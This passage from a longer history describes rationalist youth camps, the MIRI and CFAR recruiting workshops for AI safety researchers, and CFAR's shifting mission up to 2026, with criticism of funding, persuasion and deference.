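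These measures help a student who is bored or annoyed by a lecture more than one who is enjoying herself, since the organisers themselves think the conversations have more influence than the classes. Open Philanthropy, the funder, was more direct than Zhang about what it wanted. It expected ESPR to "orient participants to problems that we believe to be high impact". The instructors may sincerely leave the choice to the students, but the funder was still paying for a particular change in what the students cared about.

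The camps also let many students meet like-minded people, which they badly want. The student who recommended SPARC on LessWrong called this "genuinely amazing", especially for someone who lives far from other rationalists. Chen thought the group of friends mattered more than people realised, because it is hard to keep reflecting on one's life alone. A teenager who wants to improve the world will probably find a cause somewhere, and a camp that teaches her to question arguments may be a better place to find one than most. But if nearly all her friends share one outlook, she has more to lose by rejecting it.

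A commenter on *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young*, who organised effective altruism groups in Germany, suggested as a partial remedy that any programme for schools should repeatedly tell students to explore other paths and ideas, and to keep friends outside the movement. Organisers could also tell families plainly what to expect. Atlas named existential risk and AI among its subjects on its website. SPARC's home page mentions quantitative skills and personal growth but not AI safety, which the camp also teaches. Parents might reasonably want to know that, even though a short advertisement can't list everything.

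### Atlas's spending and its end

Even some people who liked such camps criticized the size of the Atlas scholarships. In *Atlas Fellowship why do 100 high schoolers need $50k each*, a SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected questioned the awards. A hundred scholarships of $50,000 come to $5 million, about 55 times what SPARC cost to run in 2015. Atlas also offered help with university applications from tutors paid $200 to $300 an hour, and access to a $1 million fund for projects.

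The organisers said fellows could spend the money on tuition, tutoring, equipment and travel, and use it to start projects. One sympathetic reader thought that finding altruistic teenagers of exceptional ability could be a good idea, though its value was hard to measure. That is a reason to run a selective programme, but it doesn't explain why each student needed $50,000, when SPARC had attracted olympiad medallists for years without paying them. Large awards may have reached students who had never heard of the rationalist community, but they would also have attracted people who mainly wanted the money.

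According to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship*, by July 2022 the programme had received $5 million each from Open Philanthropy and the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX went bankrupt that November. Open Philanthropy then gave Atlas $1.8 million and later $2 million more, but in November 2023 Vollmer announced that there would be no further programmes.

Vollmer gave three reasons. Funders were no longer likely to pay for the hundreds of students a year he had hoped to take. The programme had helped talented young people pursue ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also thought that, with AI advancing so quickly, they would achieve more by working on AI safety themselves. Vollmer said he had thoroughly evaluated the programme's effects but gave no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how far it fell short of his hopes.

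### SPARC and ESPR since 2024

The two older camps continued after Atlas closed, although Open Philanthropy stopped funding them too. In 2024 it made "exit grants", final payments to support an organisation while it seeks other funding. SPARC received $180,000, which brought Open Philanthropy's total support for the camp since 2016 to just over $1.7 million (Good Ventures, *SPARC — General Support*, 2024). FABRIC received $582,000, about a year's operating costs (Open Philanthropy, *FABRIC — General Support (2024)*).

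FABRIC now has a grant from another funder, Carina Initiatives, and scheduled ESPR and PAIR for the summer of 2026. SPARC has become a separate non-profit, with Zhang still its director, and planned a ten-day camp for late July at a state university near San Francisco. Teachers of its AI safety classes have worked at MATS, a research fellowship, and BlueDot, which runs courses on the subject. In an appeal for donations, SPARC put its costs at $100,000 to $150,000 a year for about 30 students, or up to $450 per student per day. Quantitative trading firms had provided $120,000, and the organisers were looking for other donors because they didn't want to depend on those firms alone.

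## Workshops that recruited researchers for MIRI, 2015 to 2020

From 2015, MIRI worked with CFAR to recruit adults who already had technical training, because it wanted researchers who could start within months and a camp for teenagers might take ten years to produce one. The MIRI Summer Fellows Program brought mathematicians and computer scientists together for two to three weeks every summer until 2019. AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS), which began in February 2018, ran for five days several times a year, and most of its participants were programmers. Both programs were free for participants.

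### The summer fellows

The summer programme began as a last-minute idea in 2015, when the organisers offered three weeks of free training that July if they could find at least 14 good participants. They told LessWrong readers that they could not have planned it a year earlier, before AI risk became a more respectable subject. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014, and leading AI researchers had attended a Future of Life Institute conference on AI safety in January 2015. Malo Bourgon (2016) wrote in *2015 in review* that the growing interest encouraged MIRI to enlarge its research team.

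One of MIRI's main problems, logical uncertainty, is how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet had time to check. Bourgon describes two requirements. First, the probabilities should respect known logical relationships. If a computation cannot output both 3 and 7, the probabilities of those two results should add to no more than 1, even before anyone runs it. Second, the probabilities should reflect observed patterns. Someone who has seen enough digits of π should expect 8 and 3 equally often, although nobody has proved this. In 2015 MIRI's researchers found a separate algorithm for each requirement, but the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Few mathematicians had met such questions in their training, so MIRI needed a way to teach the subject and see who was good at it.

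MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) describes the program's second year, when 14 people, ranging from undergraduates to assistant professors and start-up founders, came for 16 days. They began with a four-day CFAR retreat. After a day off, they took a two-day course on MIRI's research problems and then worked on those problems together for three days. After another day off, they spent three days on forecasting practice, individual meetings with MIRI researchers, plans for future work, and "security mindset", the habit of looking for ways a system could fail that its designer has overlooked. The CFAR retreat took up four of the twelve working days, and MIRI's research took up five.

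By 2019 the programme had grown to 31 people, who met at CFAR's own venue in Bodega Bay, on the coast north of San Francisco. Applications closed at the end of March, and the organisers interviewed finalists in April. Anyone they accepted had to stay on site and have no large deadlines soon afterwards. CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* lists four skills that the organisers hoped to improve:

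- understanding what drives one's own thinking, so as to allow for biases and avoid fooling oneself;
- noticing where an argument doesn't connect, and asking why one thinks one knows something, especially about the future of AI;
- knowing what leading researchers disagree about, and being able to evaluate their proposals;
- making progress on a research question and explaining it to others, while keeping watch on one's own reasoning.

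According to CFAR's *August newsletter* (2019), the fellows spent the two weeks attempting research, practising double crux and writing up their ideas for LessWrong. Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch visited to present their research agendas.

### AI Risk for Computer Scientists

CFAR had tried a similar event in September 2016, when it added a day of discussion about AI alignment to a fairly standard workshop for machine-learning researchers. Much more of AIRCS was about AI. By the end of 2019 the two programmes with MIRI took up about half of CFAR's workshop days, and mainline workshops and events for former participants about 30 per cent.

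| | Summer fellows | AIRCS |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two to three weeks | Five days |
| Frequency | Once a year | Six to nine times a year |
| Participants each time | 14 in 2016, 31 in 2019 | About 15 |
| Intended for | Mathematicians and programmers with a serious interest in alignment research | Programmers and others with strong technical skills, whether or not they knew about AI safety |
| Rationality training | About a third of the working days in 2016 | About half |
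| AI alignment | Five of the twelve working days in 2016, three of them on research | About half, with a taste of research |

CFAR advertised AIRCS workshops as happening about every two months, but one of the organisers later estimated that there were about nine a year. The higher figure may include workshops for people who had already attended one. CFAR's *December newsletter* mentions a standard workshop in October 2019 and another planned for December, which fits the lower figure.

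The summer programme looked for people who already wanted to do alignment research and gave them time to try it. The AIRCS organisers instead invited people for their technical ability and then found out whether the subject interested them. This let MIRI reach many more people, but it also meant that staff spent much of each workshop with guests who doubted that AI was dangerous.

### One candidate's experience

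Arthur Milchior describes the process in detail from the candidate's side in *AIRCS workshop how I failed to be recruited at MIRI*. Milchior had been a postdoctoral researcher in France, working mostly on logic and automata theory, and had discovered MIRI through Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel. In February 2019 Yudkowsky shared a post by Buck Shlegeris, who recruited for MIRI, urging every effective altruist who was a software engineer to apply if they could imagine wanting to work there. Milchior was not quite an effective altruist or a software engineer, but he decided to let MIRI judge whether he was suitable, much like Salamon's 2009 advice to hesitant applicants.

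He took an online programming quiz and then had two one-hour calls with a MIRI researcher. The first was a general conversation, in which he admitted he had only skimmed MIRI's work and wasn't convinced the risk was serious. The second was a technical interview with a short programming exercise. MIRI then invited him to AIRCS in California at its own expense and gave him a programming task that took two seven-hour days. It paid him more for two hours of this task than a French doctoral student earned in a day.

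The workshop took place about a month later. Participants attended 70-minute sessions in small groups, many of them not directly about AI. They learned CFAR techniques such as the inner simulator and double crux, and practised them on either a question about AI or a problem of their own. They also did three sessions of "circling", an exercise in which people sit together and try to describe what they are feeling as they talk. One participant asked why they were doing this when they had only four days and were supposed to be discussing AI.

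Shlegeris gave a talk on when advanced AI might arrive. He compared the computing power of modern machines with estimates for the human brain and for all of evolution, then asked the participants what was wrong with the argument. Milchior thought the whole approach was mistaken, because having enough computing power doesn't mean that anyone knows what program to run. He gave a narrower objection instead, because his full answer was hard to put into words and he doubted it would help him get the job.

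He said openly that he wasn't convinced the risk was as high as the staff believed. When he asked them why they were so worried, one said that existing systems were fewer than ten breakthroughs away from artificial general intelligence. Another told him his questions showed he hadn't really understood the risks. He never asked what he would do at MIRI if it hired him, because by then he felt it would be in bad taste to remind people why he had come.

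The personal exercises put Milchior in an even more awkward position. His biggest problem was that he needed a job, and the instructor helping him think about it might also have a say in whether he got one. The staff also asked him to fill in a feedback form on the workshop before telling him the result. During a trip to the beach, he told Shlegeris how hard it was to treat the event as both a workshop and a job interview. Shlegeris saw the problem but had no solution. Half a week after the workshop, Shlegeris told him that MIRI did not want to go further for the time being.

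Milchior had published his post without showing it to Shlegeris, who answered in the comments. Shlegeris called Milchior a smart, good programmer and said Milchior had done well on the paid task. He wrote that his best guess before the workshop had been that Milchior knew too little about AI safety to fit in at MIRI straight away, and that the workshop had confirmed this. Shlegeris thought he was unusually open with applicants, and agreed that the situation was awkward. Milchior replied that he would have liked to know about that guess beforehand.

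Salamon added that AIRCS was only partly a recruiting programme for MIRI, and that the organisers hoped people would go on to various careers in AI safety. He had understood her to say that nobody should explain AI risk to people who hadn't asked to hear about it, because some of them panic. She clarified that this was her own usual practice rather than a general rule, and that she tried to let people take in the subject at their own pace. In one session she had asked participants to list reasons why thinking about AI risk might be a bad idea, which suggests that she wasn't interested only in recruiting them.

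Milchior accepted that he had misremembered some conversations, and he said more than once that he was glad to have gone. A reader who knew such events thought the pressure had affected him more than it affected most people. Still, the conflict he described does not depend on those details. MIRI treated him generously by the standards of most employers, but he had a financial reason to hide his doubts at an event intended to help people think honestly about them. MIRI may also have learned less about how he reasoned because he withheld his real objection to the talk.

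### Hires and research

The clearest success was Scott Garrabrant, who attended the programme in its first summer. He was a doctoral student in mathematics who had already made progress on some of MIRI's problems, and he was deciding between joining MIRI and taking a university post. After the programme he chose MIRI, finished his doctorate in five months and started work in December 2015. In 2016 he led the work on logical induction, a method that meets both requirements for reasoning about unproved mathematics. MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, considered it the institute's most important result in five years.

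CFAR (2017) tried to establish through case studies what participants would have done without the programme. Garrabrant guessed that he would most likely have joined MIRI about six months later, though he might have taken the university post instead. Another fellow, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, was a graduate student in logic who wanted to work on AI safety but assumed that he needed several more years of training. The programme convinced him that he could begin at once, and he became a part-time research associate at MIRI. Eric Bruylant, who had also read a great deal about AI safety beforehand, joined a start-up that was building a website for discussing complex topics. All three were already interested in AI safety, so the programme probably sped them up more than it changed their direction.

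In 2016 MIRI counted one full-time and two part-time researchers from the 2015 programme. Bourgon also reports that MIRI offered a job to Mihály Bárász, who planned to join later, but credits both the fellows programme and six shorter MIRI workshops for the offers to Bárász and Garrabrant. MIRI had only three researchers at the beginning of 2015 and six at the end, so even one full-time recruit was a significant addition.

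CFAR's later impact report compared AI-focused programmes with mainline workshops. Staff scored former participants from 0.1 to 10 on how much more good they seemed likely to do because of CFAR. Because some people had attended several events, staff calculated the effect per participant in two ways. AI programmes had 3.7 times the effect of mainline workshops when every event got full credit for a person's score, and 2.9 times when only the first event each person attended got credit. CFAR took the average, 3.3.

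The precision is misleading, because CFAR's own staff chose the scores and about half of the former participants did not answer the survey. The AI programmes also started with people who were more likely to take the jobs that CFAR valued most, so selection may explain much of the difference. Of the high-impact alumni CFAR interviewed, 12 worked directly on AI safety. All 12 had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and eight already had a major interest in it.

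The August newsletter reported that eight former AIRCS participants had found new full-time jobs in AI safety since February 2018. About half of them said the workshop had played a substantial part. Four months later, CFAR (2019) counted 12 who had taken technical safety jobs or internships, six of them at MIRI. Three of the 12 had already left, two of them from internships. CFAR judged that AIRCS had played a "non-trivial causal role" in nine of the 12 cases. That is a larger share than in August, but a non-trivial role is a lower standard than a substantial one.

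With 15 people at each workshop and six to nine workshops a year, AIRCS would have had about 170 to 260 places by the end of 2019. Fewer individuals attended, because some came more than once. On these figures, at least 5 per cent of attendees took a technical safety job or internship within two years. CFAR expected more to do so, because earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to show results, but again it could say little about what these people would have done otherwise.

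The research that followed is harder to assess than the hiring. Outsiders had struggled to judge MIRI's work even when it was public. Open Philanthropy arranged an extensive review of five of the institute's best results from 2015 and 2016, then recommended a grant of $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research. By the time AIRCS began, MIRI was keeping much of its new technical work private, so if someone joined after a workshop and published nothing, outsiders could not tell whether their research had been productive.

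### Internal double crux on AI risk

Because of the secrecy, workshop participants could not examine the research that MIRI wanted them to join. Salamon recalls in *Comment reply*, her 2022 retrospective, that she tried to let them judge MIRI indirectly, by showing how well its people and CFAR's could think. In practice, she avoided asking ignorant questions about neural networks. She often gave opinions that she could back with her best guess at Yudkowsky's views, and kept quiet about ideas of her own that might look foolish. She chose some classes partly because they would make the staff seem competent. She thought at the time that she was giving people true evidence, but she now believes that she worked backwards from wanting to make them trust her.

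Salamon tells a similar story about an exercise, "internal double crux on AI risk", which she led many people through at AIRCS and the summer programme. For about 90 minutes, each person held a conversation with themselves about whether the danger was real, beginning with whether a word like "AI" referred to anything definite. They spoke on one side for what they actually expected to see happen, and on the other for what they knew more abstractly. They went back and forth until they reached a view that every part of them could accept. Salamon hoped this view would be more accurate because it would draw on everything the person knew.

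She got the idea partly from the way she and other mathematically minded people read textbooks. They may check a proof and accept that the theorem is true, yet still not see why it has to be. They then argue with themselves, perhaps by trying to imagine a counterexample and finding out what goes wrong, until the result seems obvious. Their intuition now agrees with the proof, and they understand the theorem better than if they had just memorised it.

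The comparison with mathematics works less well for AI risk. When a reader's intuition conflicts with a proven theorem, the intuition is nearly always wrong. Nobody has proved that AI will or will not destroy humanity. A participant whose instincts conflict with a clever argument may be mistaken, or he may have sensed a flaw he can't yet describe, so an exercise that helps him get rid of the conflict could make him either wiser or more gullible.

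Salamon says that internal double crux became prominent largely because it often seemed to persuade people to take AI risk seriously. In hindsight, she suspects that it often let the more verbal part of the mind confuse or overpower the less verbal part, even when the verbal part was wrong. A man she calls Bob, for example, had burned out badly while working on AI safety. After she took him through the exercise, he happily reported that he was no longer very worried about burning out again. He went back to the work, and about a year later he burned out badly a second time.

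Salamon thinks Bob's reluctance accurately reflected what the work did to him, and that the exercise helped him argue himself out of it. He may instead have had a sound reason to return and been unlucky, and a single case cannot settle which is right. But Salamon says she has several similar stories about different people and different inner conflicts. These led her to believe that people often used the technique to convince themselves of things they already wanted to believe.

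Garrabrant's experience suggests that the method was not always at fault. He told CFAR that he had used internal double crux to find a new way of thinking about a research question. A mathematician who talks himself into a bad idea will probably find out when he tries to prove something with it. Bob had no comparable test, and he took about a year to find out that he had been too confident.

### Fast and slow feedback

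Salamon wrote the retrospective in reply to a LessWrong reader, gjm, who had asked what problem CFAR shared with decades of self-help movements. She answered that the people who run such movements learn quickly whether students like a class and seem changed by it, but only slowly whether it helps them outside the classroom. An instructor can see by the end of an afternoon that a participant has become interested in working on AI, but may not know for years whether the participant does better research as a result. If instructors keep the classes that seem to work, they will mostly keep those that quickly produce a visible change in students.

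This can happen without anyone intending it. Salamon says that she sincerely wanted to help people think rather than persuade them, and believed that they would take AI risk seriously once they reasoned better. But week after week, she also saw which techniques led people towards careers in AI safety, made them admire the staff, or made them likely to defer to MIRI, and this gradually changed her sense of what good teaching was. She thinks the same happens between colleagues. A teacher who stops to check whether a technique helps with a difficult practical problem produces less material, and less exciting material, than one who doesn't, so the group pays more attention to the teacher who doesn't check.

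Years earlier, Yudkowsky had proposed as a safeguard that anyone who taught rationality should have a serious job or hobby in some other difficult field, and that nobody should earn more respect as a teacher than for their achievements there. CFAR did little to tie its classes to such outside work, and Salamon wishes it had tried harder. She had once hoped that the participants' own goals would provide this safeguard instead. But many of them wanted things like better relationships or success at public speaking, and she came to think that for most such goals, people can feel progress more easily by influencing others or themselves than by understanding the world more accurately.

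She also describes a problem that better motives would not solve. Nobody knows what every part of the mind is for, so people who try to rearrange their own thinking can easily remove something useful. She mentions adults who decided as children never to be angry, so as not to resemble an angry parent, and lost touch with an emotion they needed. Such mistakes are hard to correct because people have to judge the change with the mind they have just altered. Altering one's thinking is more dangerous in a group. If members believe that certain people can fix their psychological problems, and that any reluctance to serve the cause is probably such a problem, those people gain a great deal of power over them.

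Salamon calls the whole account guesswork and says that colleagues may disagree. CFAR's measures of success give it some support. In its 2019 report, CFAR counted jobs and internships, and said that many participants had become comfortable with the idea of working on alignment, though the staff did not understand how. It gave no comparable measure of whether anyone's research had improved. This is consistent with Salamon's account, but CFAR may have counted jobs simply because they are easy to count. Better evidence would be a record of which classes the staff kept or dropped and why, or a comparison of how long people stayed in the field after different exercises.

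She makes an exception for teaching that was close to research. The programmes that tried to help MIRI's researchers were sometimes fruitful, she writes, and what people learned there about AI improved the staff's understanding of reasoning. One technique, "Focusing", came to be valued partly because it had helped with concrete research. The psychologist Eugene Gendlin developed it as a way of attending to a vague feeling until one can say what it is about. Jessica Taylor, a MIRI researcher who had learned it through CFAR, told the organisation that she used it when she was stuck. She would ask herself why she even thought a result was possible, and the intuitions that came up often helped her make progress again.

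Salamon had given a more favourable account of the same programmes in late 2019, when CFAR took questions on LessWrong. She objected to people describing AIRCS as outreach or a way of changing careers, although she agreed that it had those effects. She said its main purpose was to help people keep their balance while they thought about very powerful AI. She explained that many newcomers became unsure whether they could still spend money on themselves or follow ordinary moral rules when so much was at stake. Someone might go to the beach with friends to avoid burning out, and find he could no longer take an interest in what they said. She liked participants to spend a few days on the subject, return to normal life for some months, and then come back if they wanted to.

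CFAR's progress report from the same period took a similar view. It estimated that career changes made up only about half of the organisation's total effect, and suggested that the rest came from better reasoning about existential risk, technical education and useful friendships. These benefits may well have been real, and Salamon's later criticism does not contradict this account. Her criticism is that she had no quick way of telling whether she was achieving her aims in 2019, not that the aims were wrong. She could see that a participant had grown calmer about AI, but could not easily tell whether he had thought the matter through or, like Bob, had suppressed a doubt that he should have taken seriously.

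### After 2020

At the end of 2019 CFAR planned to run much the same programmes the following year, but within months the covid-19 pandemic made it impossible to bring strangers together in a shared house. CFAR was already under strain. Its staff spent about a third of their working days at workshops, where they were busy for nearly every waking hour, and five of the 13 long-term employees who had left cited burnout as a substantial reason. It had enough money for about twelve months and was uncertain of its long-term funding. MIRI's need for recruits was also shrinking. In December 2020 it reported slow progress on the research directions it had started in 2017, for which it had been hiring programmers.

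MIRI then moved away from the work these programmes had prepared people to do. It came to believe that continued AI development would probably cause human extinction, and that alignment research would not be ready in time. In 2023 it began to shift towards policy and public communication, and it announced the change in January 2024, though it continued some technical research. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to a general audience in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

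MIRI has since returned to recruiting through a fellowship, though a very different one. In *Announcing*, Brewer and Barnett (2025) invited applications for an eight-week programme in 2026 with MIRI's Technical Governance Team, which studies how governments could halt or control the development of AI. Fellows would receive $1,200 a week and work full time on one project, mostly from home, after an opening week together in Berkeley. Possible projects included finding ways to detect secret AI training on monitored chips and studying what past arms-control treaties suggest about building trust between rival countries. A main aim was again to find full-time staff, but Brewer and Barnett mention no classes in rationality, and they sought people with experience in research or policy who already cared deeply about existential risk.

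## The Center for Applied Rationality's changes of purpose, 2012 to 2026

By the time MIRI needed fewer recruits, people in and around CFAR had been arguing for years about whether finding them was CFAR's job. The founders disagreed about this in 2012. Julia Galef and Michael Smith meant CFAR to be cause-neutral, teaching people to reason without deciding in advance which of the world's problems they should work on. Anna Salamon had AI risk in mind. According to the *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, Yudkowsky had found that people struggled to think clearly about AI risk and often dismissed it, and in 2011 Salamon volunteered to work out how to overcome this. She has since admitted that she handled the disagreement badly.

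A cause-neutral organisation and a recruiting organisation could teach the same class, but they would differ over whom to admit, whom to invite back and what to count as a success. If a participant went home and reorganised a hospital ward, the cause-neutral organisation could count that as much of a success as if she had joined MIRI, while the recruiting organisation would have admitted the wrong person.

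The term "cause-neutral" is also ambiguous. Effective altruists often use it to mean that they are willing to work on whatever problem matters most. Someone neutral in that sense can conclude that AI matters most and work on nothing else. A school of reasoning that did the same would no longer be neutral towards its students.

CFAR's sources of income made it harder for the organization to stay neutral. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave it $1,035,000 over two years, and each year's share equaled the fees of about 130 participants. Most of its donations up to 2020 came from people worried about AI. As Salamon explains in *What's going on at CFAR?*, much of the fee income came from effective altruists, who minded the $3,900 price less because they had heard that a workshop would make them better at doing good. CFAR would have lost much of its income if these donors and participants had stopped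 thinking it useful to their cause.

### The posts of December 2016

On 3 December 2016 Salamon announced on LessWrong that CFAR would focus on AI safety. According to the summary in Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, she believed that poor collective reasoning was a main obstacle to progress in the field. On this view, recruiting more people who agreed that AI was dangerous would achieve little if they could not think well together about what to do. The post drew 88 comments, and she soon wrote a second post to answer critics.

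She had practical reasons too. CFAR was too small to serve every cause, and its leaders already cared most about AI. Saying so was more honest than appearing to have no preference. The new aim also gave CFAR a way to choose its students. It would look for people who could do more for AI safety if they reasoned better, and who could learn to do so from CFAR.

After this, cause neutrality had to allow for staff having an opinion about AI and considering it when they chose guests. Salamon thought they could still be fair to a guest who disagreed with them by telling him everything he would want to know from his own point of view, even if they thought some of it might mislead him.

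One reader explained this with a political example. Bob, a libertarian, asks Alice, a social democrat, what she knows about a government policy. Alice could give him only the evidence for her side, or everything relevant she knows, or everything that a person with his assumptions would find credible. The reader took Salamon to be promising one of the last two, and the reply was that CFAR would at least seriously attempt it. By Salamon's later account, CFAR often fell short of this. She recalls that when critics proposed a better plan, she felt she had to adopt it, refute it or arrange things so that such people would not speak up next time, for example by withholding information about how CFAR worked.

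Another post from the debate, *CFAR should explicitly focus on AI safety*, describes the revised mission as only partly about AI. A reader replied that the main danger was to CFAR's reputation, but that CFAR could limit the damage and the idea was worth an experiment. Others thought more than CFAR's reputation was at stake.

### What the critics said

The most detailed criticism came from a lawyer who worked on homelessness. He had attended a 2011 minicamp and made a modest donation to CFAR each year, but now expected to stop donating. He feared that if the staff worked almost entirely with people concerned about AI, and socialized mostly with friends who shared that concern, they would be tempted to develop and teach only the kinds of reasoning that supported it. He thought even honest staff would learn less, because people who care strongly about AI may tend to think alike.

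He also asked how CFAR would know whether its teaching worked. People trying to slow global warming can check the average temperature, and people who have spent ten years fighting nuclear proliferation without securing or preventing a single warhead know that they are doing badly. He argued that only technical experts could judge progress on AI risk, and CFAR was proposing to train the best of them itself. He wondered how many of them could still tell CFAR that it had failed once they had learned to see it as a source of wisdom. In her 2022 retrospective, Salamon described how quick signs of enthusiasm had shaped her teaching, which supports much of this worry.

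The lawyer had no objection to special courses for AI researchers. He doubted that CFAR would gain much by putting all its effort into this work instead of half. It might run four such courses a quarter instead of two, but it would lose the techniques that people with other interests might have invented. He thought the loss could be large enough to increase the risk from AI.

Another reader answered that the benefit lay in coordination rather than in the number of courses. When everyone in a group is committed to AI safety and knows that the others are too, they can make plans that rely on one another. This is harder while the organisation presents itself as neutral. Giving up neutrality might also show outsiders how seriously CFAR took the problem. The argument is a good one for a research team or a political campaign, where people have to act together, but weaker for a school of reasoning,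 whose teachers need someone to notice when they are all making the same mistake.

Some readers were mainly concerned with trust. One donor had given less than he might have because he suspected that CFAR favoured certain causes while claiming not to. Now that CFAR had admitted this, he would give it nothing, and he offered to give more to a cause-neutral replacement than he had given CFAR. Another reader was relieved that CFAR was being open about its goals but worried that fewer people would join the community. Until then, the appeal had been "Come for the rationality, stay for the x-risk" (existential risk). The slogan describes an effective way to recruit, but one that the donor disliked.

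Another objection was that AI experts might not need the training. Someone who has mastered a difficult subject presumably reasons fairly well already, and knowledge of a field usually matters more than general thinking skill. The critic suggested that if AI safety needed more philosophy, AI experts should work with philosophers, as doctors do in medical ethics.

A defender of CFAR replied with a story about the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who helped discover the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their projects will take. Kahneman and some colleagues were writing a school textbook on judgement and estimated that they would finish in about two years. One of them then recalled that about 40 per cent of similar teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. The team carried on and took eight years.

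The story shows that expertise does not protect people from errors outside their daily work, or even from an error they study. But the critic pointed out that it also counts against CFAR, because if Kahneman could not avoid the planning fallacy after years of research on it, a short course may not help others much. The critic added that if CFAR could reliably prevent the fallacy, the software industry would pay a fortune for the method. A third reader thought this went too far, since someone can become less prone to an error without becoming immune.

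The lawyer was also disappointed in what CFAR had achieved as a neutral organisation. He had hoped for rationalist mayors, professors and Olympic athletes. Five years later he saw awkward young engineers with better social lives and perhaps 10 to 20 per cent more output, some happy families, and a couple of institutes whose success nobody could measure. Another reader reminded him of the Future of Life Institute, whose leaders had attended CFAR workshops and which relied on volunteers CFAR had inspired. In 2015, after the institute's conference on AI safety, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the field. If CFAR deserves some of the credit, this was an important result. But CFAR still called itself neutral at the time, so the pledge does not show that it had to give up neutrality to help with AI.

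The change in practice was large but incomplete, as mainline workshops continued alongside the programmes with MIRI. When Telleen-Lawton (2019) posted CFAR's newsletter in December 2019, the slogan on CFAR's website was "Developing clear thinking for the sake of humanity's future". The slogan indirectly refers to existential risk, but a newcomer would not have learned from it that AI was the priority.

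### Five quiet years and a new start

CFAR had planned a sabbatical of a couple of months for 2020 before the pandemic closed its workshops. Salamon had what she calls "something of an existential crisis" that year. She had come to think that some ways of getting many people to share one account of the world were useless, and that she had relied on them too much at CFAR and in recruiting for MIRI. She later wrote about "narrative syncing", in which people say things to bring a group into line rather than to inform it.

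In autumn 2022 CFAR ran four experimental workshops in the Czech Republic. It said in the invitation that they were free partly because they were new, and partly because the staff wanted to build something with the guests instead of selling them a product. Its next public workshop was a small one at a summer camp in Berkeley in June 2025, which it advertised with the words "We're not dead!" CFAR later wrote that this event had made the staff eager to do more. It resumed full workshops that November, and in late December CFAR (2025) published a series of posts on what it had changed its mind about.

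Salamon, now executive director, writes in the main post that CFAR no longer plans its work around recruiting people to AI safety or persuading them to support better AI policies. She used to value guests largely for how useful they were likely to be to that cause, and she thinks that she and other leaders passed this narrow standard on to the alumni. Her new rule is not to put effort into changing people unless she puts equal effort into listening to them and letting them change her.

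She also uses chess to illustrate a new argument against deference. A player who chooses her own moves finds out what was wrong with her thinking when an opponent exploits it. If she plays moves that a friend recommends, she learns much less from losing, because the reasons for the moves were never hers. Similarly, a guest who adopts a strange mental habit because an instructor says it will eventually help with AI has no good way to tell whether it was a mistake. Salamon, who says she speaks from experience, fears that people who practise this kind of deference will later find it easier to defer to a cult leader.

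She concludes from this that CFAR should not place large burdens on anyone who cannot check whether they are worthwhile. Many of the earlier staff worked more than 60 hours a week, and she compares the damage to them and their friendships to the damage a touring band suffers. All instructors now work very part-time and have other sources of income and purpose, so they should find it easier to admit that a class is useless or that CFAR ought to close. Guests should try a technique only if it makes sense to them, and keep using it only while they can see that it helps them.

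This protects people from sacrificing themselves for a benefit that never arrives, but guests will still notice whether they feel better before they notice whether they reason better. Salamon knows this problem is unsolved. She admires people at Burning Man who experiment with their identities while repairing electronic sculptures, because they can tell at once from the sculpture whether they are thinking straight. When she asked how to give workshop guests a similar test, readers suggested woodcarving, quizzes in which people state how confident they are, and data puzzles with known answers.

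### What the new workshops are for

The format is the same as before, with roughly eight hours of classes a day, according to CFAR. About two-thirds of the content is classic techniques such as trigger-action plans. The rest comes from what Salamon calls "honoring who-ness", which means treating guests as the authors of their own lives and respecting the parts of their minds they don't understand.

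New subjects include how pride in craftsmanship helps people do good work and where people find the energy for tasks that are hard or take social courage. Guests may keep a "surprise log" of times when their own actions or reactions surprised them. Salamon also borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge an economy needs is spread among many people and that no central planner can collect it. She applies this to a single mind, in which the part that makes plans and puts them into words may know less than it thinks.

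In the discussion under the post, she explains how this changes the meaning of rationality. CFAR still wants people to form true beliefs, but it has become less interested in helping them reach goals they can state, which was the instrumental half of the old definition. It now pays more attention to what gives people pride and morale, and to whether they can take in information from all parts of themselves. She had come to think that the old emphasis on stated goals contributed to burnout, because people could use the techniques to push themselves towards a goal while ignoring signs that something was wrong.

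Some readers wondered whether CFAR still offered anything distinctive. One, who had attended a workshop in 2018, now believed that emotional blocks were the main cause of bad decisions, and listed half a dozen retreats that already tried to remove them. Salamon replied that such retreats had found something valuable but were far worse than CFAR at careful reasoning about causes. She wants guests to practise this reasoning alongside the emotional work. The reader, who like Salamon had no evidence beyond personal experience, thought it might be better to learn the two separately, since a person who has never been able to cry may first need to stop analysing.

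CFAR has not simply returned to the neutrality that Galef and Smith wanted, because Salamon doesn't claim that the workshops do the most good for the world, whatever the cause. She is wary of donations from effective altruists who want a proven way to save lives with their money, and says that CFAR has no active programme to raise the general standard of reasoning in society. She has thus given up the last step of the LessWrong argument, that donors should support rationality training because it reduces existential risk, though people may still have other good reasons to attend a workshop or pay for one.

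She writes that her own motives "do and don't relate to AI safety", and she promised a separate post to explain how. She also hopes that people who trust their own judgement will be less inclined to help AI companies. One alumnus gave her some reason to worry about this. A workshop ten years earlier had finally moved him to study how to make AI more capable, which he now regarded as a bad thing to have done. He thought that most methods of making people more effective end up helping the AI researchers who worry least about disaster. If he is right, even an excellent general course could increase the danger that CFAR's founders feared.

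Another reader asked Salamon whether the workshops had any values of their own that concern about AI could not override. The question is a good test of the new policy, because someone who still fears AI as much as she did in 2016 will be tempted to make exceptions.

### Objections to the restart

Duncan Sabien, CFAR's longtime curriculum director, who left in 2019, opposed the restart in the comments under CFAR's announcement. He wrote that he distrusted the motives, methods and competence of some of the people involved, whom he did not name. He had come to believe that certain staff had aims of their own, often undisclosed and not all related to AI, and might put one or more of these ahead of participants' welfare. In June 2022 he had written to one of them with advice to stay out of any such project, and received no answer.

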